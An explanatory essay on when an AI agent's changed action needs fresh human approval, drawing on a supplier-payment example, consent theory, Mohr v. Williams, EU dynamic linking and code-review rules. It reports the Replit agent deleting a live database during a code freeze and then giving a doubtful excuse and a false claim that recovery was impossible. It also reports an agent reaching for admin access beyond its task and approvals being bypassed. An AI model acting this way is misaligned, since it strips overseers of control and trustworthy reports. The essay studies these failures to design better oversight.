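# Re-approval when an approved action changes: how human consent is kept tied to a specific proposal

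## How an agent asks for approval

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending email, running commands on a computer, changing a database or making a payment. Some of these actions can do damage or are hard to undo, so many agent products stop and ask a person first. The person's approval applies to the action as it was when the agent asked. If the action changes before it runs, someone has to decide whether that approval still applies. Re-approval is a new decision on the changed action, made before it runs.

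Suppose a company uses an agent to read incoming invoices and prepare payments. On Monday 12 October, the agent proposes to pay 4,800 euros for invoice 118 to a paper supplier's account ending in 2207 on Thursday 15 October. The finance manager reads the proposal and approves it. She has agreed to a payment with those details, any of which could change by Thursday.

### From proposal to payment

The model produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with stated arguments. Here the tool might be called "pay supplier", and the arguments are the five details the manager read. The model has no direct connection to the bank. A separate program, the agent runtime, receives the request and executes it, refuses it or pauses.

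The runtime compares the tool call with its rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's machine and lets users set deny, ask and allow rules. The runtime checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Developers can also attach hooks, which are small programs that run before the runtime checks the rules. In Anthropic's development kit, a hook can block a call, but a call that a hook allows is still subject to the deny and ask rules.

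Other toolkits let the developer write the test for whether a call needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Human in the loop*, a guide to building agents with the company's software, a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval or supply a function that decides for each call. Such a function could let a 30-euro payment for stamps go through but hold the 4,800-euro payment for invoice 118 until someone approves it.

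Deciding which actions need approval means judging their consequences. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, sorts actions by how much they matter and how easily someone can reverse them. Reading files needs no approval. Sending an email, publishing a grade or releasing software needs a person's approval of the exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure with extra logging. A supplier payment should need at least one person's approval of the exact payment.

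If a rule calls for approval, the run pauses. In OpenAI's example, the model can still decide to cancel customer order 123, but the cancellation tool does not run until someone approves. During the pause, the OpenAI runtime gives the developer's program a record of the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, which the program can show to the approver.

The proposal is the action as it stands at this moment, and the approver is whoever decides on it. The approver is usually a person, but *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that some deployed agents already hand the decision to another model.

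After the manager approves, the program records the decision and resumes the run, and the runtime executes the tool call. Nothing happens at the bank until then. An action's effect is what it does in the world when it runs, which is separate from the text of the request. In this case, the manager read a few lines on a screen, and the effect is that 4,800 euros move from one account to another.

### The gap between the yes and the action

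The proposal may wait for the approver's decision, and the approved call may then wait for the runtime to execute it.

The first wait can be very long. According to Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, a guide to building agents on its platform, people usually answer a question asked during a live request within minutes. An approval inside a workflow can take months or years, and the software saves the task and shuts down the agent in the meantime. By the time an approver opens a request that old, its details may no longer be true.

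The second wait matters more because the approver has already finished and has no reason to look again. In the accounts example, it lasts from Monday to Thursday by design. On Tuesday, the agent might read a corrected invoice and raise the amount to 5,200 euros. Or the request might stay unchanged while a colleague pays invoice 118 by hand, so the same tool call would pay the supplier twice.

Even a short wait doesn't guarantee that the approved call is the one that runs, since software can alter the call between the click and the execution. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and could measure in eight of them how tightly an approval was tied to the call it was for. In four of the eight, what ran after the approval could differ from what the approver had accepted. The audit shows what the software permits, not how often ordinary payments go wrong. The three researchers also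 propose their own approval system, so an independent repeat of the audit would be welcome.

An agent needs to ask again only after a material change, which is one that calls for a new decision. The manager will certainly want to know if the agent changes the payment's account number, but probably not if it corrects a typing error in the internal note. Engineers also try to prevent unapproved changes by binding, which means tying an approval to one action so that it cannot be used for another. They often do this with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the action's text.

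### How common approval steps are

Most well-known agent products have some kind of approval step. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued 21 widely used systems as of April 2026, including coding agents, agents that operate a computer and platforms for large companies. Of these, 15 have approval during the run, 16 limit what the agent can access, such as particular folders or networks, and 14 use written rules. Many systems combine all three.

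The count is based on public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so it omits any mechanism a company has not made public. Two researchers independently coded only a random fifth of the papers and systems, and one of them coded the rest with spot checks from the other. The 21 systems are a selection of prominent products, so 71% is not an estimate for agents in general.

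A system counts in the survey if it ships with at least one approval mechanism, whether or not people leave it on. Two of the surveyed coding agents, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI, have a mode that skips every approval prompt.

Wang and colleagues rate approval during the run as strong protection, because every sensitive action then depends on explicit human consent, but also as taking a lot of the user's attention. The protection seems strong only if the action that runs is the one the person consented to, and the audit of runtimes gives some reason to doubt that it always is.

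### What a yes can cover

So far the manager has approved one payment. She could instead have approved something much wider.

| Kind of approval | What the manager says yes to | What she has not seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single call | 4,800 euros to the supplier's account ending in 2207, for invoice 118, on 15 October | Anything that happens after she decides |
| Plan | "Match this week's invoices to our orders, then pay the ones that match" | Which invoices will match, and for how much |
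| Session | Any payment the agent makes until she closes the program | Every payee, account and amount |
| Standing rule | Any payment to this supplier below 5,000 euros, until she withdraws the rule | Every later invoice, and the account it names |

The products that Wang and colleagues surveyed usually ask for approval one call at a time. By default, Claude Code asks about each shell command, and ChatGPT asks before each call to an outside service. In OpenAI's toolkit, an ordinary approval covers one call ID, the label the software gives a single request.

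With Devin, a coding agent, the user approves an outline of the work at the start and then reviews the finished code changes. This spares the user dozens of small questions, but the outline does not contain the exact commands, because the agent has not written them yet.

Session approvals vary in scope. Copilot CLI lets a user grant permissions for a whole session. OpenAI's version is somewhat narrower. A developer can extend one approval to all later calls to the same tool in that run. Even that would be too broad for the accounts agent, because approving the payment for invoice 118 would also let it pay invoices 119 and 120.

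A standing permission is an approval given in advance for a range of future actions, as with the familiar "always allow" button. In the survey, the most common set of choices at a prompt was allow or deny, plus an option to remember the answer for the session or permanently. So with one click, a user can go from approving single calls to approving a whole class of them.

What counts as a change depends on the kind of approval. Suppose the amount on invoice 118 rises from 4,800 to 4,900 euros. Under the single-call approval, the increase counts as a change, because the manager has not approved a payment of 4,900. Under the standing rule in the table, it does not, because 4,900 is still below 5,000. Under the plan, it counts as a change only if the new amount no longer matches the order.

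The agent doesn't need to ask again when the approver is the one who changes the call. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver edit the arguments as well as accept or reject them. If the manager moves the payment to Friday herself, her edit counts as approval of the new date.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

All of this assumes that the runtime stops to ask for approval. In July 2025 a Replit agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Replit's platform lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language, and SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

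Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had told the agent "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) mentions another instruction, to always show proposed changes before making them. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

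These were all text for the model to read, and the runtime had no rule to hold back a database command until Lemkin had seen it. According to UT Austin's reconstruction, the agent ran a migration (a command that changes how a database is organised) directly against the live data, and no human saw the exact migration before it ran. Lemkin concluded that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such a platform. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

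Anthropic makes the same distinction for its own product, where instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the Anthropic runtime allows. The manager can write "check with me before you pay anyone" in the accounts agent's instructions, but enforcing that requires a program that will not release money without the manager's recorded decision.

Strictly speaking, the Replit incident is a case of missing approval. Lemkin was never shown a proposal, so there was no approved version to compare with the command that ran. A runtime has to produce an exact proposal before anyone can check whether it has changed.

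It is less clear why the agent issued the command. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results. That reply is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible excuse whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

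The command could destroy live data because SaaStr's development work and its live service shared a single database. In a post quoted by Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data while in development and called this unacceptable. He announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode that lets the agent plan without touching the code. Replit now runs development and live databases on different infrastructure. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

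## Why approval of one action does not cover a different one

Suppose that on Wednesday, two days after the manager approved the payment for invoice 118, the accounts agent reads a letter with new bank details for the paper supplier. It changes the pending payment so that the money will go to an account ending in 6431 instead of 2207. The supplier's name, the amount, the invoice and the date stay the same. The argument for asking the manager again has three steps:

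1. Her approval permits one particular action, the payment described in the proposal.
2. She weighed that payment and did not weigh the one that has replaced it.
3. Her responsibility for the outcome extends only to what she weighed.

If all three are true, nobody has approved the payment to the new account.

### What each step assumes

The claim that an approval permits one particular action rests on O'Neill's (2001) argument, in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, that people always consent to some description of an action, much as they believe or doubt a description. On Monday, "pay the supplier's account ending in 2207" and "pay the supplier at its current account" described the same payment, but the manager could agree to one description without agreeing to the other. By Wednesday, they described different payments. According to O'Neill, consent to a proposition does not automatically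 extend even to closely related ones, including its logical implications, its consequences and the finer details of what someone agreed to.

This assumes that the proposal described something definite. If the manager had approved "sort out this week's invoices", there would be little to compare the new payment with. O'Neill's view also has the drawback, which O'Neill accepts, that people consent to rather little. If the approved payment overdraws the company's account, the manager's approval of the payment does not count as consent to the overdraft.

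The claim about weighing holds only if she read the proposal. If she clicked without looking, she weighed neither payment. There is still a smaller difference between the two, because she had a chance to refuse the old payment but not the new one.

Consent affects responsibility because people use it to justify what they do to one another. If the supplier goes bankrupt the day after receiving the 4,800 euros, the people who run the agent can point to the manager's approval. If the money went to a stranger's account ending in 6431, they have no approval to point to. This assumes that responsibility depends on having had the chance to refuse, which is only partly true. The manager may also be responsible for letting the agent edit payments after approval.

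Most of the philosophy of consent concerns people who waive their own rights against other people. But the manager is acting for a company and using its money, and the agent is software. The people who build and run the agent rely on her approval, so they are the closest match to the person who receives consent.

### What fixes the scope of an approval

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) defines the scope of someone's consent as the range of actions they permit by giving it. In a review of the book in the *Philosophical Review*, Bromwich (2023) gives the example of someone who borrows a car and may run errands in it but may not enter it in a demolition derby. Philosophers disagree about why the owner's consent does not cover the derby.

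One answer is that consent covers what the person giving it intended. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* explains the appeal of this answer. Consent lets people control what others may do to them, and that control is worth little unless they also control what their consent covers. In the accounts example, if the manager meant "pay this supplier", her approval may extend to the supplier's real new account. If she had checked 2207 against the company's records and meant that account, it does not. The runtime records only her click, which is the same in both cases.

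Mistakes are a problem for the intention account. In Woodard's example, a host says "Please, bring your dog!" believing that the guest has a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. The guest may surely bring the Labrador, even if the host privately wanted no Labradors. Likewise, if the manager confuses two suppliers' account numbers and approves the payment to 2207 with another account in mind, the intention account implies that she has not approved the payment on her screen. Nobody could then rely on a record of approval. Woodard is less sure that such cases refute the account, since a defender can reply that the guest lacked consent but was not to blame.

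A second view is that consent covers what one person communicates to another. The screen showed an account ending in 2207, and the manager pressed "approve". She exchanged no information with anyone about the account ending in 6431, so her approval does not cover the new payment. Dougherty rejects this view because it makes consent depend on the other person finding out. If I leave you a note saying that you may borrow my car, then on this view I have not consented until you read it. Bromwich thinks this counts in the view's favour, because a person who never saw the note has no good reason to think the car is available. A runtime that holds a payment until it receives the approver's decision is consistent with Bromwich's position.

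Dougherty's own answer is that evidence fixes the scope. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the principle in full. An action falls within someone's consent if and only if three conditions hold:

- The person has given consent and has not withdrawn it.
- The reliable evidence available to the other party sufficiently supports reading that consent as intended for this action.
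- The evidence the other party would have after making the checks they ought to make supports the same reading.

Woodard points out that how much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. The manager's proposal named 2207, a wrong transfer could lose 4,800 euros, and a phone call to the supplier costs almost nothing, so the evidence is far too weak to support a payment to 6431. But if the agent only corrects a spelling mistake in the internal note, the evidence that she would still mean her approval to apply is overwhelming. The evidence account appeals to designers of approval systems mainly because it explains why some changes need a new decision and others do not.

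The principle is hard to turn into a program, though. Woodard and Bromwich both complain that it leaves the difficult judgements to intuition, such as which evidence a person must reasonably accept and how much checking is enough.

Ichikawa objects that Dougherty's principle confuses whether someone consented with whether the other party took enough care to find out. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the principle implies that the doctor can create the consent by studying how the patient speaks, even though the patient does nothing more. Ichikawa finds it more natural to say that the patient had consented all along, and that a doctor who performs the biopsy without checking is careless but has not committed assault.

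The difference between these accounts matters less for agents than for doctors. The accounts disagree mainly when the approver meant something that the proposal did not state, and a runtime cannot detect that, so it has to request approval again under any of them. Suppose the manager meant to pay the supplier wherever it banks. On Ichikawa's view, she may have consented from the start to a payment to a genuine new account, but the people who run the agent would still have to check before sending the money.

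### Mohr v. Williams

A Minnesota court considered a change of this kind in 1905. Mohr went to Williams, an ear specialist, about trouble with her right ear. He found a large polyp and signs of diseased bone, and advised an operation. She agreed to it after talking with her family doctor. Williams had not been able to examine her left ear fully, and nobody told her that anything was wrong with it.

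Once she was unconscious, Williams examined her left ear properly and found it in worse condition than the right, which was in better condition than he had expected. He showed the left ear to her family doctor, who was there at her request and confirmed the diagnosis. Williams then operated on it.

The jury awarded Mohr $14,322.50. The trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial, but refused to give judgment for the surgeon, Williams. The state's supreme court upheld both orders. Brown's opinion for the court in *Mohr v. Williams* compares a patient's consent to a contract that authorises the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". The court left a jury to decide whether Mohr had consented and whether the condition of the left ear was an emergency. When the case came back a year later, Lewis (1906), in *Mohr v. Williams*, restated the rule that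 without express or implied consent Williams had no authority to perform the operation, and that doing so was assault and battery.

The case is useful because the ear was the only thing that differed from what the patient had approved. The surgeon performed the kind of operation she had agreed to, and the evidence showed that he did it skilfully and that it was generally beneficial.

Williams also argued that the family doctor had consented on Mohr's behalf by raising no objection. Brown replied that Mohr had asked the doctor to come to calm her nerves, and that nothing showed she had authorised him to consent to a change in the operation. The same question arises when a second model or a colleague sees an agent's revised payment and lets it through. That counts as approval only if the company authorised them to approve changes, and being able to see the payment does not give them that authority.

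The case supports the general argument by analogy, but it does not settle the law on agents. It concerned an operation rather than a payment, and courts protect a person's right over her own body more closely than a company's bank balance.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

Under EU law, when customers pay online, their bank usually has to confirm who they are with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes the code invalid.

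If the payment for invoice 118 went through this system, changes after authentication would work out as follows.

| Change to the payment | What happens to the code |
| --- | --- |
| 4,800 euros becomes 5,200 euros | It becomes invalid |
| 4,800 euros becomes 4,700 euros | It becomes invalid, because the payer agreed to a known amount |
| The money goes to a different company | It becomes invalid |
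| The same supplier has a new account number | This depends on how the bank identifies the payee |
| The payment moves from Thursday to Friday | Article 5 does not make it invalid |

The rule avoids the vagueness of the evidence account by checking only two details, chosen in advance. That makes it easy to automate, but somebody has to choose the right details. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which answers questions about the regulation, says in *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* that the regulation does not fix how to identify the payee. A bank can use the IBAN, the international account number, but does not have to. A bank that identifies payees by IBAN would treat the new account number, 6431, as a new payee, but a bank that identifies them by name might not.

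A separate check of the payee's name covers part of this gap. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). A new regulation, which the European Parliament is due to vote on in December 2026, would extend the check to all credit transfers, probably from mid-2029. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes the check as concerning the payee's name and the account identifier. It should therefore catch a stranger's account under the supplier's name, but it would not catch a genuine new account that the manager has never approved.

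The manager's company might never encounter dynamic linking, because Article 17 lets banks skip the authentication for dedicated business payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. The regulation is therefore better evidence that the principle can work at scale than that the principle already protects payments made by agents.

### "She would have agreed anyway"

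The supplier may really have changed banks, and the manager might say yes at once if the agent asked. If the agent goes ahead without asking, it is relying on presumed consent, a guess about what someone would have decided.

The agent, or whoever runs it, would be guessing the manager's answer from the same letter that led to the change, so if the letter is wrong, the guess is probably wrong too. O'Neill worries more broadly that tacit consent has no obvious limit. Taken seriously, it may imply that people agree to everything they do not actively oppose. In a later article, *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill (2003) argues that the best reason to take consent seriously is the assurance it gives that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. Asking the manager gives her a chance to notice that the letter is false, which she would not get if the agent guessed her answer, even correctly.

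Consent can be presumed in emergencies. The court in *Mohr* would have excused a surgeon who treated an unconscious accident victim, or who found an unexpected danger to life or health during an operation the patient had agreed to. Williams did not clearly qualify, because he found the diseased left ear in a separate examination rather than during the agreed operation, and the evidence did not establish that it needed immediate surgery. By the same reasoning, if a disk starts to fail while an agent is halfway through an approved move of customer records, the agent could fairly copy the rest somewhere safe before anyone answers its request for approval. A supplier payment will rarely qualify, since waiting usually means only that the supplier is paid a day late.

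### "She approved the goal and left the means open"

The manager wanted the supplier paid and largely did not care how. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always better. The manager did not choose the minute the transfer would go out or the connection the software would use to reach the bank, and she would not want an agent to ask her about either.

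But some means were part of what she approved. Similarly, Brown's opinion leaves methods of treatment almost entirely to the surgeon's judgement but does not give him free licence to choose which operations to perform. Williams could choose his instruments without asking, but not which ear to operate on. The account number was one of the five details in the manager's proposal, so it is hard to say she left it open.

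The objection holds when the proposal is a goal or a plan, such as paying whichever invoices match the company's orders. But a broad approval can still have firm limits. For example, when a payer approves a batch of payments, the European regulation ties the code to the total amount and the specified payees.

### "The new action is safer"

An agent may also change an approved action in a way that looks more cautious. Suppose it learns that the supplier delivered one box too few and lowers the payment to 4,600 euros. Asking the manager again may seem unnecessary because less money leaves the company.

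The agent alone has judged that this is safer. The manager may know that the missing box is arriving tomorrow, or that the contract has a penalty for underpayment. Williams, too, had a medical reason for choosing the left ear. Brown treated the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith as relevant to the damages Mohr could recover, but not as a substitute for consent. A good result reduces the harm of acting without approval and may well reduce the blame.

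The objection is much stronger when the new action stays within a limit that the approver agreed to. EBA's *Dynamic linking* explains that when a card payment starts before the final amount is known, no new authentication is necessary if that amount is no higher than what the payer agreed to. If it is higher, the bank must authenticate the payer again or decline the payment. The cut to 4,600 would likewise be within the manager's approval if she had approved "up to 4,800 euros", but she approved exactly 4,800.

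The agent can, however, withhold the payment without asking her, because her approval allows the payment but doesn't forbid withholding it. It should still tell her, because she and the supplier both expect the payment to be made on Thursday.

### "Asking every time defeats the purpose of delegation"

The European Banking Federation, an industry association, argued to the European Banking Authority (EBA) that online grocers should be allowed to charge a higher final price without a second authentication, provided that the shopper had agreed in advance that the price might rise and the increase stayed within reasonable expectations. Its reasoning was that shoppers pay before the shop has weighed the vegetables or replaced out-of-stock items. Staff might pick the goods at four in the morning, when the customer is no longer logged in, so a second authentication would delay the delivery or lose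 the sale.

Repeated requests for approval are a real burden, with agents as well as groceries, but that does not mean the first approval covers the higher price. The federation's argument is about how often to ask, and a business can ask less often without applying an approval to something it did not cover. A shopper can approve a higher maximum at the start. European banks can also let customers keep a list of trusted payees. The bank must authenticate the customer in full when they create or change the list, but can then skip that step for payments to anyone on it. The manager could do much the same for the agent by giving it a standing permission, provided that she sets the limits herself.

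The objection does have force against treating every difference as a new action. Ichikawa makes a similar criticism of Dougherty's principle, which seems to require a foreign-trained doctor working among xenophobic patients to ask each of them whether they accept a foreign degree. An agent that asked about every detail an approver might care about would be just as impractical. Asking that often would also weaken the argument for asking, which assumes that the approver weighs each proposal. A manager who has dealt with twenty corrections to internal notes in one morning may not read the next request, which could be the one with the new account number.

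## Deciding whether a change is material

A test for material change can fail in two ways. A miss is a changed action that runs even though the approver should have decided on it again. A false alarm is a request for a new decision that nobody needed to make. Four tests are worth comparing:

- Any difference: ask again if the pending action differs from the proposal in any way.
- Listed fields: ask again if one of a fixed set of details has changed, such as the recipient, the amount, the data sent out, the tool, the timing or whether the action can be undone.
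- Consequence or capability: ask again if the changed action would have a different effect, or would use a power that the approved action did not need.
- The approver's wishes: ask again if the approver would have wanted to be asked.

### Eight changes to the same payment

The table applies each test to the payment the manager approved: 4,800 euros for invoice 118, to the account ending in 2207, on Thursday 15 October. In this example, the invoice is due on 30 October, and the company can cancel an ordinary transfer until Thursday morning but can never cancel an instant one. The listed fields are the six named above, and the recipient field holds the account number.

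| Change | Any difference | Listed fields | Consequence or capability | The manager's wishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent corrects a typing error in the internal note | Ask | Run | Run | Run |
| The amount rises by 40 cents | Ask | Ask | Run | Run |
| Invoice 118 becomes invoice 119, for the same amount | Ask | Run | Ask | Ask |
| The account becomes 6431 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
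| The amount falls to 4,600 euros | Ask | Ask | Unclear | Ask |
| One payment becomes two of 2,400 euros | Ask | Ask | Run | Ask |
| The date moves back a week, to 22 October | Ask | Ask | Run | Unclear |
| An instant transfer replaces the ordinary one | Ask | Ask | Ask | Run |

The last column is a guess about one imaginary manager. She wants to hear about the split payment because many companies limit the size of a single payment, and splitting a payment can get around that limit. She doesn't mind the instant transfer because she has already checked the account.

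If those guesses are right, the any-difference test raises three false alarms and misses nothing. The listed-fields test raises two false alarms and misses the wrong invoice number. The consequence test raises one false alarm, but it misses the split payment, and its result for the lower amount is unclear. I would not read these counts as error rates, since the eight changes were invented to show where the tests differ.

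### Any difference at all

This test is the easiest to automate, and it can miss only changes that happen outside the request, such as a colleague paying the invoice by hand. Its weakness is false alarms, a familiar problem in code review. On sites such as GitHub, a developer proposes code changes in a pull request and a colleague approves them. The developer may then add more code before the changes are merged into the main version of the program. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, from OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security, recommends cancelling the approval when that happens, because buggy or insecure code could otherwise get in without review.

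Cancelling approvals too readily also causes problems. Bitbucket, a competitor of GitHub, had a setting that could cancel approvals even when the proposed code had not changed, for instance when the developer reworded the message describing it. Atlassian's *We are introducing a new premium merge condition in the repository settings* announced an option to keep the approval in such cases.

In *Can not merge pull requests after approval*, a discussion thread on GitHub, users complain that the site cancelled their approvals although nobody had added any code. One of them got past the problem by switching off the rule that cancels approvals. With the rule off, an old approval also stays valid when someone does add new code, so a false alarm can lead to a missed change. A few forum complaints don't show how common this is.

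### A difference in listed fields

Europe's dynamic linking is a listed-fields test with two fields, the amount and the payee. Such a test misses changes to any field not on the list, like the invoice number in the table. It also treats every change in a listed field alike, so a 40-cent change counts as much as a 4,000-euro change.

Comparing the wrong field can make the test nearly useless. Gerrit, another code-review tool, lets a project keep approvals when a new version changes the same files as the previous one, according to Gerrit's *Review Labels*. A developer could then rewrite most of an approved file and keep the approval, but would lose it by renaming the file.

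One improvement is to check a field's value as well as whether it changed. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 55 kinds of action by coding agents. Whether some of them need explicit permission depends on the details of the call. For example, sending code to the main branch, the shared version of a program, is out of scope without permission, but sending it to a separate working branch is not. A payments list could similarly ignore increases below one euro.

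In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) sort actions by damage and reversibility, as the UT Austin slides do, but they warn that coarse categories block safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain. For supplier payments, the list can be short because a payment can go wrong in only a few ways. An agent that runs arbitrary commands on a computer would need a far longer list, which would never be complete.

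### A difference in consequence or capability

A consequence test is based on what the action would do, so it can ignore a reworded note and detect a harmful change in an unlisted field. But it is difficult to find out what an action will do before it runs.

The runtime can try some commands in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that does this and gives the approver, a model, a short report of the effects. In one case, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In another, a requested database command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves actions in place of the user, had let both commands run. The reports gave the approver enough evidence to block them, and the agent then completed both tasks more safely.

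The method added little reading or delay. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record of what happened, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command the approver allowed. But two chosen cases cannot show how often the method works, and some effects, such as those of a 4,800-euro transfer, cannot be rehearsed in a sandbox the way a deletion can be tried on a copy of a database.

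Even a perfect forecast of a change's effects may not settle whether the change is material. For example, the cut to 4,600 euros could be better or worse for the company, depending on its contract with the supplier.

Capabilities are easier to check than consequences. A capability is the power to do a certain kind of thing to a particular resource, such as reading a folder or paying a listed supplier. If people approve capabilities, a changed action needs a new decision only when it requires a capability they haven't approved.

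In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) works out how this could apply when one agent passes work to another. Each step in the chain must have less authority than the one before. The last agent may do only what everyone in the chain was allowed to do, and only while those permissions last. Suppose the manager can approve payments of up to 10,000 euros, and the accounts agent can pay listed suppliers up to 8,000. The accounts agent hands the transfer to a payment agent whose limit is 5,000 until Friday. The payment agent can then pay only listed suppliers, up to 5,000 euros, until Friday. If the invoice rises to 5,200 euros, the payment agent has to stop because the payment exceeds its authority.

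Tallam also argues that allowing and refusing are too few options. The runtime could pause the action, pass it to a person, reduce the agent's powers, change the arguments, wait for some condition or undo an effect. Passing the 5,200-euro invoice to the manager would probably be best. Tallam's implementation calculated the authority correctly in every trial, but nobody has yet evaluated the full system with a live agent.

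Capability tests are good at catching an agent that tries to use more access than its task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

The weakness is that many harmful changes need no new capability. If the capability is "pay this supplier up to 5,000 euros", a payment to account 6431 uses the same capability as a payment to account 2207. To distinguish them, the manager would have to include the account number in the capability, which brings back the problem of choosing the right fields.

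### The approver's wishes

Of the four tests, asking whether the manager would have wanted to be asked is the closest to Dougherty's evidence account of consent. I also used it as the standard for counting the other tests' errors. But a runtime cannot look up her wishes, so a person or a model has to guess them, and each wrong guess produces a miss or a false alarm.

The approver's own wishes can also be the wrong guide. A manager who hates interruptions may prefer not to hear about new account numbers, even though the company requires her to check them. The test works better if it asks what an approver doing the job properly would want to decide, though that takes even more judgement.

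### Weighing the chance of refusal against the cost of asking

Under a simple rule, the agent should ask again when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the approver would refuse the changed action, L is the loss if it runs without her approval when she would have refused it, and c is the cost of asking. The product p × L is the expected loss from not asking, which the company avoids by paying c.

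If a request takes three minutes of the manager's time and her time costs 40 euros an hour, then c is 2 euros. The other numbers below are guesses.

| Change | p | L | p × L | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 cents more | 1% | €0.40 | €0.004 | Run |
| One week later | 10% | €15 | €1.50 | Run |
| 4,600 euros instead of 4,800 | 20% | €50 | €10 | Ask |
| New account | 5% | €4,800 | €240 | Ask |

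With a possible loss of 4,800 euros, asking is worthwhile unless the chance of refusal is below about 1 in 2,400, and nobody could be that confident from a letter alone. The one-week delay is a much closer case, because the result would change if L were 25 euros instead of 15.

The rule assumes that the manager reads the request and catches the problem. If she catches only a fraction d of the changes she would refuse if she read them carefully, asking is worth d × p × L. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking about the lower amount would be worth 1.36 euros, which is less than it costs, but asking about the new account would still be worth about 33 euros. The testers reviewed software commands, so a finance manager may do much better with payments.

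The rule fails when the approver has a right to decide, whatever numbers are used. Suppose the agent charges the paper to the marketing department's budget, and the department's head normally approves such charges. He accepts 999 out of 1,000, and a wrong charge would cost 200 euros to sort out. The expected loss is 20 cents, so under the rule the agent would not ask him. But it is his budget, and he could fairly complain about not being asked even if he would have agreed. Similarly, the court in *Mohr v. Williams* did not excuse the surgeon even though the operation had probably helped.

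The approver's loss of authority can't be counted as part of L, because bypassing the approver is equally wrong whether or not they would have refused, so the wrong doesn't shrink when p is small. It would have to be a separate amount added to p × L, and nobody could set that amount without first deciding which choices belong to the approver. The rule is useful for details that the approver has left to the agent. Decisions that the approver or the company has reserved should go on a list, and a change to any of them should always trigger a new request.

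### Where established rules draw the line

Code review, nuclear safety and medical research all have rules for when an approval still holds after a change. The rules differ a good deal, partly because the approvals cover different things.

Gerrit sorts each new version of a proposed code change by how it differs from the last one, and copies a reviewer's vote to the new version if the project allows this for that kind of difference. These votes include "Code-Review", which normally means that a person has read the code and thinks it is right, and "Verified", which means that the code compiles and passes its tests.

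| What changed | Code-Review vote | Verified vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing except the version's identifier | Kept | Kept |
| Only the message describing the change | Lapses | Kept |
| Only the surrounding code, with no conflicts | Kept | Lapses |
| The proposed code itself | Lapses | Lapses |

The defaults make sense because the tests run the whole program. New surrounding code might make them fail, but rewording a message cannot. A human reviewer, by contrast, has read both the message and the proposed lines. Whether a change is material therefore depends on what the approver was checking. If a warehouse clerk confirms that the paper arrived and a manager confirms the bank account, a new account number cancels the manager's approval but not the clerk's.

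Unlike approvals, a reviewer's strongest objection in Gerrit stays in force across every later version until the reviewer changes it. An agent runtime should probably do the same. If the manager refuses a payment to 6431, the refusal should still apply when the agent moves the payment to Friday. When an approval lapses, Gerrit puts the reviewer back on the list of people who need to look at the change.

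According to *About protected branches*, GitHub records the exact set of changes that a reviewer approved and, if the project has switched on the relevant option, cancels the approval when that set changes. A 2023 update, described in *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*, extended the option to some changes in the surrounding code. So if only the surrounding code changes, GitHub may cancel an approval that Gerrit would keep by default. The update also made an approval count only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.

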